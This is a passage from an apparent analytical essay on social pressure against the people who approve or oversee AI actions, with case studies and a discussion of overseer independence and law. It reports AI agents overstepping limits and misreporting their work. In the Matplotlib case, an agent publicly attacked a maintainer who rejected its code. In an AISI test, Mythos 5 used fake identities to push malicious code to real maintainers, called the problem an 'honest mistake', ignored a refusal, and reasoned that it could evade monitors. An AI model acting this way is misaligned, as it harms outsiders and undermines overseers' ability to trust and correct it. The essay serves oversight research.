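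The testimony in favour of the model was also serious. One man credited it with talking him out of suicide, and a former family therapist feared that removing it could lead to suicides. OpenAI had to weigh such accounts against the harm, but it couldn't do so by counting posts, because people who have died or are still deluded are unlikely to join a campaign against a chatbot. In October 2025, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "they really didn't want". The users who loved it could accept a risk to themselves, but they couldn't accept it on behalf of other users.

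### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on the agent software OpenClaw. The change was meant to make the library slightly faster, but Shambaugh explained that the task was intended for human contributors.

The agent answered with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it where Shambaugh had rejected the code. According to *WTF*, Mossdorf's article for the German technology site Heise, the agent used the post to call Shambaugh obsessed with performance and to complain that he had accepted his own 25% improvement but not its 36% one. It also made more personal attacks. A day later it published an apology, admitting that it had "crossed a line".

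The third parties were the people who read the agent's post, not the agent, whose own code was under review. Many of these readers believed the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and not to his account or the full discussion. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it fits the idea that onlookers tend to believe the version they read first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* also links to an Ars Technica article about the dispute, which the site retracted because it contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

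One reader of Shambaugh's blog wrote that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on its merits and not because of who submitted it. The agent made a similar argument, "Judge the code, not the coder", and this is a fair objection to a project's rules. But Matplotlib had reasons for its rule. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes volunteers facing a flood of AI-generated submissions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside so that new programmers could learn from it. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change himself.

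The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and said they gave the agent very little guidance, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

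Nobody can verify the operator's story. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack by itself, but that a person could also easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He based this partly on the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and on how fast it produced long posts. Shambaugh faced the same post and the same readers whether or not the operator directed the attack. If the operator directed it, the case is a clear example of the third premise, that someone who wants an approval can create pressure on purpose. If not, an AI system tried to turn the public against its own reviewer without anyone asking it to.

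His refusal probably held in part because he was applying an existing rule. The project required a human to take part in any new code contribution, so he didn't have to defend a personal judgement about this agent while strangers were calling him prejudiced. The maintainers also discussed the speed gain, the only claim in the attack that bore on the code, and found it too fragile and too variable between machines to be worth having. They would have turned the change down even without the rule.

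The pressure was also weaker than it might have been. The agent had no power over Shambaugh's job, and it wrote under a single name that people could identify as an AI's. In the XZ Utils attack and in a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, accounts posing as separate people pressed maintainers. The case is public because Shambaugh refused and wrote about it, and a maintainer who gave in to a post like this would have much less reason to tell anyone.

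## Invented supporters, deceived bystanders and impersonated colleagues

Scott Shambaugh would have found it harder to keep refusing the agent's code if several programmers he had never met had each written to him to say that the code was good and that he was being unfair. If those programmers had been made up, he might not have noticed.

An *invented supporter* is a person who doesn't exist, usually a sock puppet who endorses a request or complains about a delay. A *deceived bystander* is a real, sincere person who has been misled. An *impersonated colleague* is a real person whose name, voice or face someone else is using. The table shows how each would look to the engineer with the payment change.

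| | Why the message is persuasive | What she finds if she checks the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Invented supporter | Several people seem to agree | No trace of the person, or only a new account |
| Deceived bystander | The sender is real and acts in good faith | A real person who did write the message |
| Impersonated colleague | She already trusts the sender | A real colleague who knows nothing about it |

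A deceived bystander passes that check, so the engineer has to ask where the person got the information. If a customer writes that the engineer is personally blocking her refund, it helps to learn that a stranger told her so in a chat that morning.

### When an AI system plays the third party

Suppose the payment agent emails the engineer as "Dana from the fraud team" while its change is waiting for approval. It isn't obvious whether Dana counts as a third party, because the term includes invented people but excludes the AI system under review.

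Anyone predicting how the engineer will react should count Dana as a third party, because the engineer believes she is dealing with a colleague. But the engineer should give Dana's message only the weight of the agent's own word, because the agent wrote it. If the agent has already written in its summary that the change is safe, the engineer learns nothing new from a message in which Dana agrees.

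When it is unclear whether an AI system is posing as a third party or persuading people directly, one test is to imagine the message signed with the system's name. The system is posing as a third party if the message would then be much less convincing, and persuading directly if it would be just as convincing. A different AI system, such as an assistant that sends complaints on a customer's behalf, is an ordinary third party, and its claims deserve as much trust as its record justifies.

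An engineer who finds out that Dana doesn't exist should refuse the change and have somebody stop the agent, even if she can see nothing wrong with the code. Harmless changes rarely need a fake reviewer, so the deception is evidence that this one may be harmful.

### The takeover of XZ Utils

Many Linux systems rely on XZ Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin helped design its file format in the 2000s and maintained the programs without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how Collin came to share control of the project with an attacker.

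A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch in October 2021, followed by others, all apparently harmless. On 22 April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending. Collin had already accepted four others. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

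Kumar's emails then became harsher. On 7 June he wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's mental health, but that "the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work.

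On 29 June Collin replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they built their first release. In February 2024 they hid a backdoor in the software that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. A month later someone using another unfamiliar name, Hans Jansen, asked the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the newest version, and several more strangers supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later. The following day, 28 March, the software engineer Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor, and Debian went back to an older version.

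The seven emails that Cox lists from Kumar and Ens contain almost no evidence about Jia Tan. Without the senders' names, they amount to a complaint that the project was slow and needed more help, which Collin had already admitted. Kumar and Ens asked him to share control, not to approve harmful code, and once he had shared it, Jia Tan no longer needed his approval for each change. Someone who expects an overseer to refuse a request may do better to press for a different overseer.

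Cox believes the pressure worked. It probably helped, but after only two of the seven emails Collin had already raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan, who had been sending useful patches for months. A tired volunteer with a capable helper might have made the same decision later without any complaints.

The claim that one person or group ran all these accounts is inferred and has not been publicly proved. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases, and Cox concludes that they were likely fakes. Someone who values privacy might also use a new address for a mailing list, but it is less plausible that several such people independently pushed for the same newcomer in 2022 and that another group of strangers then pushed for the backdoored version in 2024.

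The lobbying probably gave Collin less reason for suspicion than it seems to in hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 helpful newcomers is an attacker, that half of attackers bring fake supporters, and that strangers lobby for 5% of honest newcomers. Lobbying is then ten times as likely to accompany an attacker as an honest newcomer, but it raises the chance that a particular newcomer is an attacker only from 0.1% to about 1%. That is too little to accuse anyone, though it would justify asking for a video call or a reference before handing over control of software that so many computers depend on.

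By the end Collin had become a deceived bystander himself. On 20 March 2024 he proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm. A kernel developer who checked the proposal would have found that it really came from Collin, who had worked honestly on the software for well over a decade.

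### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on the attempt, but in July 2026 an AI system tried something similar within four days.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had seven of them try to break into simulated computer networks across 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to see what they could do. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations, 19 times in total by AISI's count.

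| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of it. The agent's instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. After the permitted methods failed, the agent concluded that a machine in the test network downloaded software from an open-source project, and it tried to get malicious code into that project. The project's developers had no connection to the test.

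The agent submitted the code under a false identity and emailed the maintainers as if it were a person. An outside developer then ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to have fixed it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion. A maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent kept pressing for approval until it reached the limit on how much text it could process in the run.

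In the second account, an AI system clearly posed as the third party. If the agent had signed those messages as the author of the code, they would not have counted as a second opinion.

Unlike Collin in 2022, the maintainer had evidence about the code itself, which somebody else had already found. The invented reviewer could answer it only with an assurance. The outside developer also gave the maintainer an ally, like the truthful partner in Asch's experiments. It isn't clear whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning. AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

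The incident is weak evidence of how often AI agents invent supporters in ordinary use. The test combined a nearly impossible task with an open internet connection and missing filters, and AISI accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. They don't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent went beyond the test even though its instructions were correct. One agent also left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a fake identity can outlast the run that created it.

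### What the model stated about its targets

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. On 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation into whether that belief explained its behaviour.

For AISI's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its code, when it was relying on a written summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

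With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked, including in all 25 trials with the full 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They call their evidence for that cause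 indirect, since they had no details of the training. They also had to rely on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the original run. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a warning about harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up.

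A reminder about real people worked well in Anthropic's early replays but hardly at all in AISI's trials. Timing may explain most of the difference, because AISI intervened when the agent had already settled on its plan and was about to submit the code. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI changed the facts in its summary.

AISI's trials suggest that when an overseer asks an AI system whether its action would harm anyone, the system may answer truthfully without that answer affecting what it does next. A second AI system that monitors the first can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's false reasoning made the actions look acceptable. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the AISI attack at once.

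### Why newer models did better

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has to solve a security challenge and can attack an outsider to do so. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
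| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Models sometimes created a false identity without completing the attack. Opus 4.8 did so in 27% of its runs, and might have completed more attacks if it hadn't often run out of room. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may have behaved as it did because it thought nobody could be harmed.

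Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, both here and in the company's own replays, where they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI says it can't separate that from the possibility that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the tests. The newer models raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the runs AISI analysed for this.

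Both explanations could be partly right, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of a later model, Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. Researchers could test this by trying to suppress the awareness inside the model and counting the attacks again.

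Even if training explains the improvement, it removes only one source of invented supporters. People can still write fake endorsements by hand, as somebody probably did for XZ Utils, or generate them with a different model.

### The Arup video call

An invented reviewer has no history with the overseer. An impersonated colleague can draw on years of it.

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It mentioned a secret transaction, and he suspected a scam. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with faked versions of the financial officer and several other people, who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. He made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million) before he contacted head office and learned that nobody there had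 asked for them. Hong Kong police described the fraud in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The call combined several of the pressures described earlier: a superior wanted the payment, a group of colleagues went along with it, and their faces were familiar. It also felt like a check, because it seemed to settle the employee's doubt. But the people who wanted the money had set up the call, and he didn't use any other channel before paying, so he had no independent confirmation. A conversation with head office later exposed the fraud, and it could easily have taken place before the first transfer.

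### Calls to the help desk

Company help desks reset passwords for employees who are locked out. The staff approve or refuse access requests all day, usually from callers they can't see. An impostor who phones to ask for a reset is making a routine request, as was the impostor who posed as a doctor and phoned in an order to Hofling's nurses.

Attackers have used such calls to begin some expensive breaches. In August 2023 somebody broke into the systems of Clorox, the cleaning-products maker. Clorox later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for US$380 million. Quoting recordings in its complaint, Clorox says Cognizant's staff gave a caller new passwords without asking for proof of identity. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for limited help-desk work, not to manage its security.

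The casino company MGM Resorts was attacked the following month and estimated that the attack cost it about US$100 million in lost earnings. The attackers reportedly found an employee's details online and called the help desk in that person's name. If so, the help desk, like Clorox's, did not make the caller prove their identity, but the published accounts of this call are less direct evidence than the recordings quoted in the Clorox lawsuit.

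In April 2025 attackers forced the British retailer Marks & Spencer to stop taking online orders for weeks. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Its chairman told MPs that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving an outside company. He did not publicly describe the check that had failed, so the case is weaker evidence about help desks than the other two.

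The phone calls were only one cause of these losses. After getting a password, the attackers still had to move through the companies' systems, and other defences failed to stop them. Help desks also turn away false callers, but those calls seldom reach the news, so we can't estimate from the known cases how often impersonation succeeds. The cases do show that one employee's routine approval can be the first step towards a loss of hundreds of millions.

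### The question that ended a call

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received messages about a confidential acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but were sent from an unfamiliar number. He then got a phone call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive had become suspicious, so he said he needed to verify the caller's identity and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

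The question worked because the answer was not public and the real Vigna could have given it in seconds. It wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had been reading the executive's messages, and calling Vigna back on a known number would have been a stronger check. But the executive could ask the question without refusing anything or accusing anyone, which matters to somebody who fears offending a superior.

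The Arup employee had been suspicious too, but unlike the other man, he didn't check his suspicion against anything the caller couldn't control.

### How easily someone can create the pressure

The third premise was that someone who wants an approval can create the pressure on purpose. Mythos 5 and the faked colleagues at Arup show that this can be done, since false third parties did press people for approvals. They leave open how well such pressure works and how many people could produce it.

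Inventing supporters probably takes less effort than it used to. The Mythos 5 agent wrote its own endorsements during a test, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A person with a similar model might need little time and no talent to do the same. But the agent ran without its usual filters, and the maintainer still refused. The case shows that an AI system can produce such pressure, but not how well it works.

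Experiments on persuasion can't settle that by themselves, because many of them measure changes of opinion, which are only indirect evidence about approvals. People can change their minds about an economic policy without facing any consequences, but an overseer has to put her name to a decision and may have to defend it later. She can also run a test or ask for the fraud figures. These differences should make her harder to persuade than someone answering a survey.

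Other differences make the overseer more vulnerable. Normative influence may lead her to approve a change she still believes is unsafe, and a survey of her opinions would not detect this effect. Collin's emails and the Arup call only had to obtain one decision, not change anyone's general views. An attacker who fails with one overseer can often try another, or come back the next day under a new name, so a modest average effect may be enough.

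A more direct test would give working reviewers the same flawed change, show half of them a few invented supporters, and compare how often each half approves it.

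## Independence and the power to refuse

The fourth premise of the argument was that existing safeguards leave much of the pressure on overseers in place. One safeguard is to make the overseer independent of the people who want her approval. But "independent" can mean several things, and a company can honestly use the word for an overseer who still faces most of the pressure.

### Four parts of independence

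An organisation can grant or withhold each part of an overseer's independence separately.

- *Authority to refuse*: her refusal stops the action, and nobody who wants the approval can reverse it.
- *An outside reporting line*: the person who assigns and appraises her work does not belong to the team that wants the approval.
- *Protection from retaliation*: refusing in good faith can't cost her job, pay or prospects, and somebody has the power to enforce this.
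- *No personal gain from approving*: her bonus, shares and promotion don't depend on how much she approves.

The engineer reviewing the payment change can stop it from going live, but she has neither an outside reporting line nor protection from retaliation. The manager who wants it live tonight also appraises her, so a refusal could cost her a bonus. The retailer could give her an outside reporting line by moving her to a risk department whose head doesn't care about the launch date. She would still lack protection if the launch team had a say in whom to lay off next.

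People outside an organisation are often independent of it but have no power to refuse. The EDPS describes how Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

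Even together, the four parts don't protect an overseer from all social pressure. Lasse Collin had full control of XZ Utils, no boss, no salary to lose and nothing to gain from Jia Tan's patches except some help, yet he shared control after strangers complained. Independence mainly removes pressure from managers and targets, so an angry customer or someone posing as a supplier can still write to an independent overseer.

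### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, builders must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

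Neither article mentions pressure from other people, reporting lines or personal gain. The word "authority" covers the first part of independence, and a court might well decide that an overseer lacks authority if her manager forbids refusals. "Support" could include protection from retaliation, but the word is vague and courts may not read it that way. Article 31 of the Act requires the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems to be independent of the companies they assess, but organisations have no matching duty towards their own overseers.

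These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, this group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, as the trade association Leaseurope reports. An agent that maintains a shop's payment software probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the engineer may never benefit from these articles.

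The EDPS's 2025 briefing deals with pressure more directly, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS holds that overseers can act freely only if they fear no consequences, explicit or implicit, for overriding a system. It recommends regular external audits that check, among other things, whether an organisation encourages its staff to challenge the system. It also presents a proposal by the scholar Johann Laux to limit or rotate supervisors' terms so that they don't come to share the interests of those they supervise.

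Auditors will need more than approval rates to detect social pressure. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust it or may have stopped thinking for themselves. An auditor would have to ask them what happened after they last disagreed with it.

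### Boeing's delegated engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft manufacturers to do much of its checking. Selected Boeing employees examine designs and aircraft and sign on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. Like overseers at an AI company, they can withhold a signature that their employer badly wants.

The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee investigated and published results from a survey Boeing had run among these employees in November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Of the respondents, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

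The survey supports the premise that approvers face pressure. It doesn't show that anyone signed something they would otherwise have refused, and "potential undue pressure" could cover anything from a threat to a tight schedule. The 29% figure is more worrying for a company that relies on staff to report pressure, because it suggests many cases would never reach senior management.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which lets the FAA fine supervisors at makers of large aircraft for interfering with employees who do work for the FAA. The Act defines interference as either blatant behaviour, such as harassment, berating or threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the employee's decision, or giving the employee additional duties that conflict with the FAA work. It also gives the FAA a say in who does this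 work and forbids manufacturers to stop these employees from talking to the regulator.

The first definition covers a supervisor who shouts, but probably not one who quietly asks an engineer to think like a manager, as happened the night before the Challenger launch. The right to talk to the regulator may matter more, because it gives an isolated employee an ally outside the company.

An expert panel set up under the same Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings that Boeing used to decide whom to furlough. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over the company's safety culture.

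The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, according to the FAA, a member of the unit had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet standards, and a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed that person to sign anyway to keep deliveries on schedule. The law did not prevent this, but the FAA could investigate and propose a penalty because it had authority over the approval. If a company appoints its own AI overseers, no regulator can investigate or penalize such pressure unless the law provides for one.

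### Laws that protect people who object

Current and former AI company employees asked for protection from retaliation in a June 2024 open letter. California lawmakers have since responded, and members of Congress have introduced a bill. The EU already had a general whistleblower directive, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act.

| Measure | Who is protected | What they can report | Status |
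|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff at developers of the most powerful models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers generally, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Covers the AI Act from 2 August 2026 |
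| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Security flaws, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Bill, introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a reviewer who objects to a release that might harm a few vulnerable users would have to rely on other laws. The federal bill would cover less extreme dangers, but it lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

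The delay to the AI Act also weakens the EU's protection for whistleblowers. Until the oversight duties apply, a company doesn't breach them by giving its overseers no authority, so an employee who reports this will find it harder to claim protection under the directive.

All three measures protect people who report a problem, but an overseer's main task is to refuse. She may refuse because the evidence is weak, without believing that anyone has broken a law or created a grave danger. California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity only if that activity would be illegal. For most refusals, an overseer's protection therefore has to come from her contract or her employer's rules. Boeing's experience with furlough rankings suggests that those rules should cover pay and layoffs as well as dismissal.

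### Outside reviews of Anthropic

An AI company can also invite outsiders to check its judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. METR (2026) examined the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had since appeared elsewhere, and it found the report's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

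In October 2026 METR published another review, this time of the section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

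A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because reviewers who want to publish may soften their criticism in advance. Nothing suggests that this happened here. But readers can't tell from published reviews how sparingly a company uses its veto, because they never see the reviews it blocks.

By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had already announced different terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still demand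 the removal of certain sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI similarly had no right to approve publication.

The first results under wider access came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding became public even though it was awkward for Anthropic. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could disclose that there were redactions and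 whether its findings depended on them.

A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

METR has an outside reporting line but no power to refuse. Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a warning about it. METR's protection from retaliation is also limited, because it depends on Anthropic for access. On personal gain, Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,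 and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. Friendship isn't one of the four parts of independence, but it may matter, because the conformity experiments found that people conform more to members of their own group.

### Knowledge, accountability and ways around a refusal

One objection to independence is that outsiders know less. The FAA delegates work to Boeing's engineers largely because they know the aircraft. Similarly, a reviewer who has never worked on the payment system may miss a danger that the engineer would see at once.

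Some of this loss is avoidable. The four parts of independence concern who can overrule, appraise, punish and reward the overseer, so she can keep her desk beside the developers and her access to the code. Similarly, Anthropic decided to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. An independent overseer also needs colleagues to learn from. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that workshop participants who had checked an AI system's grading of student tests wanted to exchange views with other overseers. A risk department with several reviewers could offer that without putting any of them back under the launch team.

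It may also be worth accepting an overseer who knows less in exchange for independence. In the earlier threshold example, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests differed by 2, and an overseer who knows less would see a smaller gap. The table again treats approving a harmful request as 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so it counts 19 points for each harmful approval and 1 for each mistaken refusal, over 1,000 requests of which 50 are harmful. The two independent overseers use the best threshold for what they can see.

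| Overseer | Gap between averages | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, no pressure | 2 | 8 | 151 | 301 |
| Insider, pressure has raised threshold to 2 | 2 | 25 | 22 | 497 |
| Independent, knows somewhat less | 1.5 | 11 | 215 | 431 |
| Independent, knows much less | 1 | 15 | 293 | 586 |

With these invented numbers, the independent overseer does better than the insider under pressure if the gap she sees is at least about 1.3. Below that, the company would be better off with the insider. The comparison assumes that pressure affects every request. If it affects only a few, the insider makes fewer serious mistakes overall, though the requests affected by pressure may be the ones that matter most.

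An overseer protected from retaliation still needs to be accountable, because she might refuse requests out of excessive caution or a grudge and leave the retailer's customers waiting for their refunds. The protection covers refusals in good faith, and someone with no stake in the launch can still review her record. That review should count harmless requests she refused as well as harmful ones she approved. Laux's proposals, as the EDPS presents them, include letting people challenge oversight decisions in court.

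Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had investigated properly, and that companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. This is a good approach where publication is possible, but Anthropic's redactions limit it, because outsiders can't check a judgement that rests on evidence they can't see. A regulator or a court-appointed expert could examine such evidence in confidence, but METR's current terms don't provide for that.

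The hardest objection to answer is that people will go around an independent overseer. If she refuses a developer's change, the developer can submit it to another reviewer or split it into smaller changes that need no approval. SE Gyges argues similarly that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

The best defence is to take the choice of overseer away from the people who want the approval. In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, and didn't let Boeing issue some of these certificates again until September 2025. Boeing could not look for a more agreeable signatory, because the FAA decided whether to delegate. Inside a company, the head of risk could similarly decide who reviews a change.

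Anthropic, by contrast, still chooses its own evaluators. It has signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies pledge to work with independent evaluators, so dropping METR without a replacement would break a public promise, but replacing it with a more lenient evaluator might not.

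## Approval procedures and training that weaken pressure

An overseer with a secure job and an outside reporting line can still get repeated emails from an angry customer or a threat from someone posing as a supplier. Her company can't stop these messages, but it can decide in advance how she should respond, so that less depends on how firm she feels at the time.

### Independent confirmation

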